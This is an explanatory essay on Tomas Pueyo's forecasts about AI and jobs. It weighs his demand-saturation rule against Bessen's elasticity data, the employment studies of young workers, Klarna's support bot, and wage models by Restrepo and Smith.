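# Tomas Pueyo on AI, jobs and the economy

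## Which jobs Pueyo expects AI to take

Tomas Pueyo is a writer and former technology executive who publishes the newsletter Uncharted Territories. Jim O'Shaughnessy, host of the podcast Infinite Loops, introduces him as a French-Spanish writer, engineer and entrepreneur. Pueyo has degrees in engineering and business, and spent more than a decade building tech products in Silicon Valley, rising to vice-president of product and growth. He became widely known in 2020 for essays on Covid-19 such as "The Hammer and the Dance". He launched the newsletter in 2021 with the post *Enter the Uncharted Territories of the 21st Century*, in which he says his Covid essays drew over 60 million views. By then he had started a book on automation, AI, inequality and their effect on politics.

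Since March 2023, Pueyo has argued that AI may destroy jobs faster than economies create new ones. These are his main posts on work. Those marked "paid" have a free opening, but only subscribers can read the rest.

- 21 March 2023: *When Will AI Take Your Job?*, his rule for telling which jobs will grow and which will go (free at first, now paid).
- 23 March 2023: *How Fast Will AI Automation Arrive?*, on speed and barriers (paid).
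- Late March 2023: *Can We See the Impact of Automation in the Economics Statistics?*, a dialogue with an imaginary sceptic.
- 30 March 2023: *Automation*, against the argument that earlier waves of automation turned out well (paid).
- Spring 2024: Pueyo's quarterly update on AI and work, with examples from customer service, illustration and translation.
- 6 February 2025: *AI Weeks When Decades Happen*, a restatement of the rule (paid; the free part ends after software developers).
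- 21 November 2025: *When AI Takes Our Jobs*, on who loses work first and what follows politically. Pueyo added two posts on remedies on 26 and 27 November.
- 24 January 2026: *AI in 2026*, a survey of trends that includes the effect on jobs (paid).

### Demand saturation

The 2023 rule starts from two occupations that fared very differently under automation. Automation here means a machine or program doing a task that someone used to do for pay. Spreadsheets let anybody do sums that had taken accountants days, yet Pueyo points out that accountants more than doubled as a share of the population in 50 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that their number grew fourfold in the 40 years after 1979, when VisiCalc, the first electronic spreadsheet, came out. Eldar Maksymov, an accounting professor at Arizona State University, attributes this growth to latent demand, since people had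 always wanted more financial analysis than they could afford. Farmers also became far more productive, but their jobs largely disappeared.

Pueyo explains the difference as a sequence. Automation reduces the labour needed for each unit of a product, so each unit costs less to make. If firms compete, prices fall or quality rises. People then buy more, sometimes so much more that firms hire extra workers for the tasks that machines cannot yet do. Eventually buyers have about as much as they want, and lower prices no longer lead them to buy much more. Pueyo calls this demand saturation. Food reached this point long ago, and he remarks that nobody buys 30 avocados because they are 30 times cheaper. After saturation, productivity keeps climbing while sales barely grow, so employment drops.

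He takes the pattern from the economist James Bessen, who in *Automation and Jobs* (2019) traced two centuries of US textile, steel and car manufacturing. Output per worker rose at a fairly steady rate in all three industries. Employment rose for decades, and for about a century in textiles and steel, before it fell. In 1958, American mills making broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers, and primary steel employed over 500,000. By 2011, those numbers had fallen to 16,000 and 100,000. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), a book chapter on the same data, Bessen attributes most of that loss to technology and changing demand, and part of it to trade, especially since the mid-1990s.

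Productivity growth alone cannot explain the turn, because it was much the same on the way up and on the way down. What changed was the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. Bessen's column *Automation and jobs* (2019) puts it in terms of wardrobes. In the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothing, and cheaper cloth released a large pent-up demand. By the middle of the twentieth most people had full closets. His estimates, which he calls very rough, fall steeply in every case:

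| Industry | Elasticity early on | Elasticity late |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen assumes a competitive industry in which labour is the only cost. In such an industry, productivity gains raise employment only if the elasticity is above 1. If workers become one per cent more productive, the price falls by one per cent and sales rise by a percentage equal to the elasticity, but each unit needs one per cent less labour. The percentage change in employment is therefore the elasticity minus one. For every one per cent gain in productivity, employment in the cotton industry rises by about 1.13 per cent when the elasticity is 2.13 and falls by almost one per cent when it is 0.02.

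Bessen also explains why elasticity should fall. Cloth has many uses, some worth a lot to the buyer (a first set of clothes) and some worth little (draperies), and people buy it for every use whose value exceeds the price. If the values are spread evenly from zero to a maximum *b*, the elasticity at price *p* is *p*/(*b* − *p*), which is above 1 until the price falls to half of *b* and below 1 after that. Employment peaks at that halfway point. Bessen proves that a turning point also exists if the values follow a normal, lognormal or exponential distribution, and the lognormal version fits his three industries closely. He leaves out close substitutes and the business cycle, and actual employment drops below his curve once imports have a significant effect, after 1982 in steel and after 1995 in textiles.

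Pueyo illustrates the growth phase with invented figures for clothing. Automation cuts the work needed to make a garment from 10 days to 3. Labour cost per garment falls by 70%, total cost falls by perhaps 50%, and competition halves the price. Customers then buy four times as many garments. For every garment it used to sell, the industry now needs 4 × 3 = 12 days of work instead of 10, so employment rises by 20%.

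Jobs grow only if sales rise by a larger factor than labour per unit falls. In Pueyo's example, labour per unit falls by a factor of 10/3, or about 3.3, so fourfold sales add jobs. Threefold sales would have meant nine days of work instead of ten, a 10% loss of jobs. Quadrupling sales at half the price implies an elasticity of 2, close to Bessen's figure for cotton in 1810, so the example is realistic for an industry at the start of its life. An elasticity of 1 is not always enough to preserve jobs. The break-even elasticity here is about 1.7, because the price falls by less than the labour per unit. Pueyo is pessimistic about construction jobs for this reason. Land, materials, financing and permits make up most of what a home costs, so cheaper building labour would barely lower the price or raise sales.

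Pueyo's figures stop at the growth phase. In a hypothetical next round, better machines cut the work per garment from three days to one, and the price halves again. Most customers now have full wardrobes, so they buy only six garments where they bought four. The industry needs six days of work, down from 12, and employs 40% fewer people than before any automation began.

Pueyo departs from his source, Bessen, on the effect of speed. He writes that if productivity grows fast enough, it will "drown latent demand" and tip an industry into job losses. Bessen holds that the elasticity of demand decides whether jobs grow or shrink, and that the speed of automation decides only how quickly. While demand is elastic and people still do part of the work, faster automation creates jobs faster. I think they disagree less than it sounds, since rapid price cuts also end the period of elastic demand sooner,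 so employment peaks earlier. Bessen himself allowed that AI might saturate markets such as finance and health after a couple of decades.

Bessen's arithmetic also holds only if people keep some part of each job. If a machine does the whole job, extra sales create no work for anyone. Full automation has been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Pueyo expects AI eventually to do every human task, at which point his rule would no longer apply.

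### Superstar economics

When one worker's output can reach everybody, a few top sellers earn most of the income, as in football and recorded music. In 1960 the Brazilian club Santos reportedly paid Pelé $150,000 a year, about $1.1 million in today's money. Cristiano Ronaldo made $93 million in 2017 at Real Madrid, while the average player in the Spanish league made about $850,000. Pueyo attributes the gap between Pelé and Ronaldo to distribution, since he does not think Ronaldo was much better. A club once sold seats to its neighbours, who had no other team to watch. Television and the internet now carry a match anywhere for almost nothing, so fans can follow the best league in the world, and a club that wins slightly more often earns far more.

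The arithmetic from the clothing example also explains the effect on jobs here. The marginal cost of a recording, the cost of serving one more customer, is close to zero, and so is the extra labour. Sales would therefore have to grow almost without limit to keep employment up, but people have only so many hours to listen.

Pueyo's evidence for music is weaker than his reasoning. He claims that the number of US vaudeville theatres fell from roughly 1,500 to a few hundred over the 1920s, but a footnote admits that he got the numbers from ChatGPT after failing to find better ones. His editor found estimates of 800 to 1,200 at the peak and 300 to 400 at the end of the decade. That is still a steep fall, though cinema was drawing the same audiences. Pueyo also notes that the top 1% of pop stars took 26% of concert revenue in 1982 and 56% in 2003, but this is evidence about income and shows little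 about how many musicians had work.

He expects new companies to follow the same pattern. If a founder can start a business alone because software handles the coding, design and marketing, the business will not need tens of thousands of employees later. In his dialogue on the statistics, Pueyo compares Kodak, which had 150,000 employees in the late 1990s, with Instagram, which a team of about a dozen built and sold for $1 billion. Kodak's workers did not lose their jobs to a machine that Kodak bought. He thinks economists miss many such losses because they look for them inside the firms that automate, and those firms are the winners.

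### Industry by industry

Pueyo's clearest example is content creation. A studio such as Pixar needs 600 or more creative people for three or four years to make one film. Pueyo expects AI to take over much of the concept art, editing and music, until a teenager with no budget can make something extraordinary. Because viewers already watch for many hours a day and cannot watch much more, he expects the best creators to prosper and audiences to get better films, while average illustrators, editors, singers, journalists and writers lose their livelihoods.

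Education, healthcare and law also consist largely of information, but the need to adapt to each customer used to protect them from automation. AI can now tailor its answers, so Pueyo looks at each part of these jobs separately. In education, he expects AI tutors to teach better than human teachers. But schools also look after children, and parents want adults who care about their children, so he thinks education jobs may hold up better than teaching itself.

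In healthcare, Pueyo expects AI to take over diagnosis and treatment plans while nurses continue to handle patients. He predicts more healthcare jobs in the coming years, because cheaper and better diagnosis would bring in people who now put off seeing a doctor. Demand for radiologists is consistent with this prediction so far. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once predicted that they would soon be displaced, but they are now in greater demand than ever, according to *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, a post on the economics newsletter Noahpinion.

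Pueyo gives numbers for law, but they do not quite support his conclusion. In his example, AI removes 80% of the work in a case, so each lawyer can handle five times as many, and competition cuts prices by 60%. Pueyo writes that lawyers will then earn more, more people will be able to afford them, and legal employment will grow. A lawyer with a full caseload would take in twice as much (5 × 0.4), but the profession grows only if the price cut raises demand to more than five times its current level. With a price elasticity of 1, demand rises to 2.5 times its current level and half the lawyers are no longer needed, while with an elasticity of 2 it rises to 6.25 times and the profession grows by a quarter. Pueyo gives no reason to expect one elasticity over the other.

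He does consider a different limit, which is a shortage of judges. In that case lawyers could not take on more cases, however cheap they became, and a fifth of them could do all the work. He thinks the best would take the market and the rest would lose their jobs. He adds that AI is already replacing paralegals. By contrast, Bessen, writing before large language models, found that paralegal jobs had increased alongside the use of software that searches documents for litigation.

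In 2023, Pueyo thought physical work was safer because robots could not yet replace people at most of it. Self-driving trucks were not reliable enough, since a truck that drives correctly 99.99% of the time still crashes too often. He expected trucks to drive themselves on motorways first, and cited one that made four round trips between Dallas and Atlanta in just over five days, which would take a lone driver more than 10. He thought cheaper haulage might even add local delivery jobs until those were automated too.

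Many places legally limit how many children each childcare worker can look after, so a nursery with excellent AI would still need the same staff and charge the same fees. But Pueyo thinks parents might get around this rule by keeping their children at home with an AI tutor while they work remotely, and nurseries would then lose their customers.

### Who loses work first

In 2023, Pueyo summarized the jobs at risk as those that are "mostly intellectual and not regulated". By February 2025, he had widened this to include manual work, writing that robots were about to become good enough to do it. He wrote that the only jobs to stay safe in the long run would be those where people value dealing with another human and those protected by strong, unavoidable regulation.

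In November 2025 Pueyo added that he expects new graduates and low-skill staff without management duties to lose their jobs first, followed by middle managers. His example is a marketing director who has already automated her own team. The occupations he lists include auditors, consultants, lawyers, customer service representatives, translators, insurance underwriters and loan officers. In each, he expects the superstar pattern again, with the most productive people keeping their jobs at much higher pay. He says this is "maybe" already why graduates struggle to find work, but employment data would be needed to settle that.

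In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a March 2026 post, the economist Alex Imas ranks the risks in almost the opposite order. He agrees that demand elasticity matters, but also considers the number of tasks in a job. In many jobs, the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others, so a consultant's good analysis is worth little if the client never understands it. Automating some tasks frees time for the others. If a machine does two of a job's four equal tasks as well as the worker did, the worker has twice as much time for the remaining two. Total output then quadruples if quality rises in proportion to time. Output would stay the same even if the machine did its two tasks only half as well.

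Long-haul drivers lack this protection because driving is nearly their whole job. A firm that automates it saves the entire wage, so it has a stronger reason to pay for the technology. Imas therefore worries more about truckers and warehouse workers than about consultants. A reader commenting on his post suggests that people in jobs with many tasks, such as consultants, may become more valuable with each task AI takes over, then lose their jobs overnight once it can do the last one. If that is right, Imas and Pueyo disagree mostly about how long these workers will benefit before AI replaces them.

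### The missing elasticity

Pueyo's rule can't predict what will happen to an occupation unless the elasticity of demand for what it produces is known. Without that, the rule fits either outcome, since job growth can be explained by large latent demand and job losses by saturated demand. Bessen could estimate his elasticities because he had long runs of data on prices and sales, and he calls the response to AI an empirical question. The studies of computers and robots that he cites found job gains in some industries or firms, losses in others and sometimes no effect.

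Pueyo mostly judges elasticity by asking what people still want. He asks whether you already have all the healthcare you ever wanted, and answers that you probably don't. But people can want more care without buying three times as much of it when the price halves. He adds the qualification "At least until now" even to accounting, his model example of latent demand.

He concedes much of this in a footnote, where he says he is offering a way to reason about each industry, not declaring what will happen in it. Some of his forecasts are much firmer than others. His optimism about healthcare depends on an unknown elasticity, but his pessimism about average content creators and trial lawyers does not, because viewers' time and the number of judges are limited whatever the price.

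## How fast he expects it, and what the job figures show

Pueyo's earliest forecast, from March 2023, was that automation would arrive "extremely fast" because several exponential trends were driving it. He thought it was probably "a matter of years, at most decades, in some cases months". In education, he expected personal AI tutors within months or years.

In March 2024, Pueyo pointed to a survey of AI researchers whose expected dates had moved "a lot" closer within a year. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put their questions to 738 researchers in 2022 and to 2,778 in October 2023, all with recent papers at leading AI venues. A 2016 survey had asked many of the same questions. These are the years by which the combined answers gave machines a 50% chance of doing the work better and more cheaply than people:

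| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

Pueyo guessed that the dates would keep moving closer, but one year's change is weak evidence for that. Of the 32 narrower tasks in both recent surveys, such as folding laundry, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. For 15 of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, researchers gave later dates than they had then.

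The wording of the questions also greatly affected the answers. Researchers asked to name the year when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities in set years implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues also cannot explain why researchers expected automating every occupation to take about 70 years longer than automating every task, when an occupation consists of tasks. The questions about tasks and occupations were both about what would be feasible, so the answers don't predict when employers would adopt the technology.

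In a February 2025 post, Pueyo explains why he expects automation to speed up. He thinks the main limit is a shortage of people who can automate jobs, since an entrepreneur needs years and millions to turn an idea into a product. Once AI can do that work, he expects it to take hours. Automating a job would then be faster than training a person for a new one, so workers who lost their jobs could not retrain fast enough to stay ahead of automation.

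In January 2026, Pueyo wrote that AI progress had accelerated over the previous two years. He cited a 300-fold fall in the cost per task within a year, and a rise in scores on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test, from below 20% to 55%. He wrote that one model "might well be AGI", meaning AI that can do all human tasks. The free part of the piece ends there, before the section on jobs.

Professional forecasters expect a slower schedule. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039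 and a median year of 2050, while the median year for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, was 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives, very roughly, an overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

Even so, many people could lose their jobs to AI long before it meets that demanding standard. The panel may also be too cautious. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3 hours and 24 minutes. The evaluator METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

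### Why the statistics looked calm

In early 2023, US economic data showed little sign of mass job losses. Pueyo addressed this objection in his dialogue with an imaginary sceptic, whom he calls "techno-foolish". Several of the sceptic's lines come almost word for word from *American workers need lots and lots of robots*, a September 2022 post by the economist Noah Smith on Noahpinion.

Smith first points out that the share of Americans of prime working age (25 to 54) with a job was back at about its 1990, 2007 and 2019 peaks. Total factor productivity, the output that extra labour and capital cannot explain, was growing more slowly than in the late 1990s. If machines were replacing people on a large scale, productivity should have been booming, as it did when farming mechanised. Smith also lists studies of Canadian, Spanish and Japanese firms that took on more staff after adopting robots.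 Countries with many more robots than the US, such as Germany and South Korea, employ a larger share of their workers in manufacturing.

The worry is also old. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) recall that President Johnson set up a national commission on automation in 1964, which recommended a guaranteed minimum income to support workers through an expected wave of job losses. That wave never came, and a substantially larger share of Americans have jobs now than in 1964.

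Pueyo responds to the employment figures by instead counting everyone over 16, starting in 1950 and separating men from women. Measured this way, the share of men in work has fallen considerably. But this group includes students and pensioners, so longer education and an ageing population would lower the figure even without automation. He does note that participation has also fallen among prime-age men. He eventually gives up on the aggregate figures because women's entry into work, migration, trade and many other factors affect them at the same time.

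His better argument, which he illustrates with Kodak and Instagram, is that job losses fall outside the firms that automate. The number of travel agents halved in 12 years as Booking.com and TripAdvisor took the agencies' customers. The agencies themselves had not bought machines to replace their staff. Blockbuster needed shops, tapes and local staff in every country it entered, while Netflix could expand mostly by translating. Pueyo calculates that Netflix creates 130 times as much value per employee.

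One of the studies on Smith's list supports Pueyo here. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka followed Spanish manufacturers and found job gains at firms that adopted robots and substantial losses at firms that did not. Other research on the list is harder for Pueyo to dismiss. Mann and Püttmann looked at whole local labour markets, which include the losing firms, and found that advances in automation increased employment. Such a study could still miss jobs lost to a website that takes customers from every town at once.

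Pueyo claims that companies that automate destroy more jobs than they create, but he gives examples of the losses without totalling the jobs lost and created. The total should also include jobs created elsewhere, because people who pay less for films and holidays have money left for other things, and some of that money pays wages in restaurants, gyms and clinics.

He gives three explanations for weak productivity growth. First, the usual comparison starts in the exceptional years after the Second World War, and growth slowed in 1973, long before the internet. He also quotes the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis, who point out that a free product typically adds nothing to GDP, however much people use it. Google and Wikipedia therefore barely show up in the figures. Finally, new technology takes time to raise productivity. Electricity took about 50 years to have much effect, because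 factories first had to abandon layouts built around a steam-driven shaft.

These are reasonable explanations for weak productivity growth, but none of them is evidence that jobs are disappearing. Pueyo's evidence for job losses is a chart in which all the productivity growth comes from industries becoming more productive, while workers move to less productive ones such as education, construction and healthcare. He concludes that technology has pushed them there. But people also spend more on healthcare as they get older and richer, and hospitals hire to meet that demand. His chart doesn't distinguish between a nurse who was never displaced from another job and a former travel agent who retrained as one.

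### Inequality as the sign to watch

Pueyo expects people who lose their jobs to automation to take worse ones because they need the income, so unemployment can stay low even as automation harms workers. He therefore looks for the harm in inequality. Because each extra copy of a digital product costs almost nothing to make, the income goes to the few people who built it and own shares. WhatsApp sold for $22 billion in 2014, or about $400 million per employee. If he is right, high-paid and low-paid jobs should both grow in number while middle-income jobs decline, and the highest incomes should rise faster than the rest. He cites the economist David Autor, who found that US automation had replaced middle-income routine jobs with lower-paid ones.

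Smith noted that wages at the bottom had been rising faster than wages at the top for about a decade. Pueyo replies that comparing high-skill with low-skill jobs gives the opposite result, and that wage figures leave out most of what the richest people earn.

The second point is sound, but he gets the tax rate wrong. He writes that Americans in the top bracket pay 37% federal tax on compensation and only 15% on long-term capital gains. The 15% rate is for people with middle and fairly high incomes. Top earners pay 20%, usually plus a 3.8% tax on investment income, so the gap is about 13 percentage points, not 22. They can still put off the tax as long as they keep their shares.

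Economists also disagree about how much the top earners' share of income has grown. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, in *Distributional National Accounts* (2018), found a steep rise since 1980 in the share of pre-tax income going to the top 1%. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, in *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024), also started from tax data but found a much smaller rise, with little change after taxes and government transfers. Much of the difference comes from how each team allocates income that does not appear on tax returns. Pueyo accepts that redistribution reduces inequality but thinks the pre-tax trend matters more because it shows where the economy is heading.

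For some years after 2020, US wages did the opposite of what Pueyo's account predicts. David Autor, whom he cites on the shrinking middle, found with Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew in *The Unexpected Compression* (2023) that fast pay growth at the bottom had undone a sizeable part of the rise in US wage inequality since 1980. It had also reduced the wage advantage of a college degree, which is close to the high-skill comparison that Pueyo prefers. They attribute much of this to a tight labour market in which employers had to compete for low-paid staff. That could reverse in a recession.

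Pueyo concludes that all the numbers are "perfectly consistent" with automation destroying jobs. This is weak evidence, because he fits opposite results to the same view. He counts falling employment among men as a sign of automation, and he explains high employment by saying that people have taken worse jobs. He would also take strong productivity growth as a sign of automation, but he attributes weak growth to tech products being too cheap to register. He does name a result that would count against him, writing that if digital companies were not destroying jobs, inequality should be stable or shrinking and many new industries should be hiring. He also says there is a serious chance, not a certainty, that most jobs are doomed.

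Rising inequality would not prove him right either. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* blames inequality on workers' weak bargaining power, and argues that higher productivity has not historically brought higher inequality. A fairer test would compare workers whose jobs AI can do with similar workers whose jobs it can't, or follow displaced people into their next job. Pueyo's 2024 post quotes a study that followed American telephone operators. AT&T mechanised more than half of the US network between 1920 and 1940, and a decade later veteran operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work.

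### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) made the first kind of comparison in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from the payroll company ADP. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with.

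They found no widespread displacement overall. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, compared with 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the less exposed ones. That shortfall of 19% was up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

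This happened mostly because firms hired fewer young people. Departures fell in both exposed and less exposed jobs. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright, while employment held up or grew where they use it to assist their own work. The pattern fits Pueyo's November 2025 prediction that new graduates would suffer first. A national total can hide such a change, since workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample.

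The most serious objection is that exposed occupations employ more graduates, so something other than AI may have hurt young graduates in general. Without controls, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the gap to 9 points. In the sample of firms that starts in 2021, it reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI could be affecting employment through education, because language models are good at the textbook knowledge that colleges teach. They also find a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree.

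Exposed and less exposed jobs were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Critics have also blamed higher interest rates. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) answer that rates affect overall hiring but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately in exposed jobs. The gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. It remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in hiring programmers can't be the whole explanation. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

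Household surveys show less disruption. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, by members of the Budget Lab at Yale, examines how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and describes a broadly stable labour market. The lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

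Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied recent graduates because they were the people most likely to be affected. Unemployment in this group did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed did not change this result.

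*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors had initial declines of 5 percentage points in employment and 13% in earnings, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. An unemployment rate could miss some of this harm because a graduate who takes a worse job is not unemployed, as Pueyo had argued in 2023. The paper is the best evidence so far for that part of his account, though it covers people starting their careers and not those who lose a job mid-career.

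Evidence on pay is less settled. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. In occupations where people used AI heavily, they found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter, and they found no significant effect for top earners. This fits the widening gap between low and high earners that Pueyo expects, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment adjusted while base pay did not.

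### Customer service

Customer service was one of the first occupations in which Pueyo could cite a large employer replacing workers with AI. In March 2024 he wrote that a "pretty basic" bot had replaced 700 full-time agents at Klarna, the Swedish payments company. The bot resolved most enquiries within two minutes instead of 11, led to 25% fewer repeat enquiries and saved $40 million a year. This did not surprise him, because he had looked into automating customer service as chief product officer of a startup and concluded that a bot could answer most questions, since most were basic. He expected the best agents to get more interesting cases but thought the jobs of "the vast majority" were probably doomed.

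Klarna itself claimed only that the assistant did work equivalent to that of 700 full-time agents, not that 700 people had lost their jobs. In his February 2025 post, Pueyo quoted the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, as suggesting that automation would let Klarna cut 1,800 jobs across the business. Three months later, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of customer service, and that Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna kept the bot for routine enquiries.

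Pueyo's rule about demand saturation suggests job losses across the occupation, since cheaper support doesn't give customers many more problems to call about. Klarna's reason for recruiting again matches an exception he made in February 2025 for work where people value dealing with another human. That exception may protect few jobs, though, if a bot can settle most enquiries, as he expects.

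## What he expects for growth, wages and political stability

Pueyo opens his November 2025 post, *When AI Takes Our Jobs*, with an invented scene set in New York in 2035. Alice, a marketing director, has automated her own team. An android brings her a dismissal notice and a Tesla robot she is buying in instalments. Unemployment is 20%, her son has never found work, and she doesn't know how she will pay the rent.

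This is more pessimistic than his view in 2023, when he expected more displaced people to end up in worse jobs than in no job. A post from that year quotes a reader whose son managed an Amazon distribution centre. The reader said that robots there did the complicated order picking while people did increasingly menial work, and that the share of new staff who lasted 100 days had fallen from about 75% to 30% in two years. Pueyo still thinks some people will take lower-paid work, but that Alice may not find a job.

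He thinks the danger will come in the first years after AGI, while firms still employ people for many tasks that AI could do. He expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at everything, to later make energy and raw materials almost free. He calls that world a utopia but worries about whether societies will hold together until it arrives.

### Growth and bottlenecks

Some readers object that AGI as Pueyo describes it would make GDP per head grow by 5%, 10% or even 20% a year, and that such growth has never happened. He answers that GDP per head grew by 7.2% a year between 1934 and 1944, doubling in a decade. US growth in that period was even higher, at about 9% a year on official data, but the decade is a poor precedent because it starts near the bottom of the Depression, when millions of workers and many factories stood idle, and ends at the peak of war production. Between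 1929, before the slump, and 1947, after factories had returned to civilian goods, US growth averaged about 2.5% a year. Pueyo's other comparison is better. He says nobody in 1700 would have believed that some economies would grow by 2% per head a year for 250 years.

Pueyo thinks the best case against an upheaval comes from the economist Tyler Cowen. In Pueyo's paraphrase, if AI makes intelligence abundant, another bottleneck, often a rule, will limit progress. Housing regulations will still restrict building, drug approval will still be slow, and environmental reviews will still take years.

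Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, emphasises people more than rules. Like Pueyo, he points to electricity, which took the United States 40 years to distribute well. He expects AI to spread faster, but to take more than a year or two because organisations have to rebuild themselves around it and the people in them are slow. He rejects the prediction of mass unemployment and expects large new sectors in which people gather data for AI or take part in experiments. He thinks regulators would still want drugs tested on humans even if AI could simulate their effects.

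Pueyo replies that rules survive because interest groups care about them more than the public does and spend more to defend them. He asks whether those rules might fall faster if AI can do the work of lobbyists and political communicators. Cowen offers some support for that premise, describing a think tank advertising for one person who would use AI agents to do the work of an entire think tank.

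But the defenders of a rule can buy the same agents. Cheap lobbying changes the outcome only if it helps the public more than organised groups. It might, since an agent could attend the zoning hearings that most people ignore because the issue isn't worth their time. Other delays would remain however good the lobbying, such as a trial that follows patients for five years.

Pueyo attributes the gap between two forecasts to these bottlenecks. He writes that economists expect AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth, while AI practitioners expect it to add 3 to 5 points. If growth would otherwise be 2% a year, the economy would be 28% larger after ten years on the economists' forecast and about 80% larger if AI added 4 points.

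Economists disagree more than this contrast suggests. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated a total productivity gain of at most 0.66% over ten years, while Goldman Sachs economists in 2023 expected about 1.5 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's figure is low mainly because he assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate only about 5% of tasks within the decade. So part of the disagreement is about how much work AI will do, which Pueyo's reply about lobbying doesn't address.

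### What happens to wages

Pueyo expects the most productive people in each industry to get large pay rises, while many of those who lose their jobs try to become nurses or electricians. In *AI: How Do We Avoid Societal Collapse and Build a Utopia?*, published five days later, he adds that this rush will lower pay in those trades too.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models what AGI would do to pay in the long run. He assumes that computing power keeps growing and that enough of it can replace a person at any task. A worker's labor is then worth as much as the computing it saves. Suppose a machine needs 50 units of computing to do an hour of a bookkeeper's hardest task, and each unit could produce $1 of output elsewhere. Employing her frees 50 units, so she can earn up to $50 an hour. If she asked for more, a firm would use the machine instead.

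Her wage therefore stops rising with the economy. If all human work does as much as 100 units of computing and the economy has another 100 units of its own, workers receive half of all income. Once the economy has 9,900 units, they receive 1%, though their wages haven't changed. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power.

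Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they would produce what such workers produced before AGI. In a competitive economy, no such move can raise total output, so the workers must already contribute at least that much where they are. Competitive firms pay them what they contribute.

The proof covers workers as a group, so individuals can still lose a lot. If the speed of automation depends on better algorithms, firms automate a task as soon as the method exists. People whose tasks AI can't yet do earn a large premium, which disappears once AI learns the last of those tasks. This is close to what Pueyo expects for the next few years, except that the workers he expects to benefit would eventually lose their premium too.

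Noah Smith is more hopeful. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay he reposted in 2026, he relies on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work for which it gives up the least value elsewhere. In his example, a unit of computing can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces only $200 in the same appointment. It still makes sense to give the human doctor the appointment, because the computing can then be used for engineering, where it produces more value.

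Smith stresses that this outcome is possible and not guaranteed. It requires a limit on AI that doesn't apply to people, such as scarce computing power or a legal cap on the land and energy that data centres use. Horses also had a comparative advantage, in pulling things, but they lost the competition with cars for urban land and human attention.

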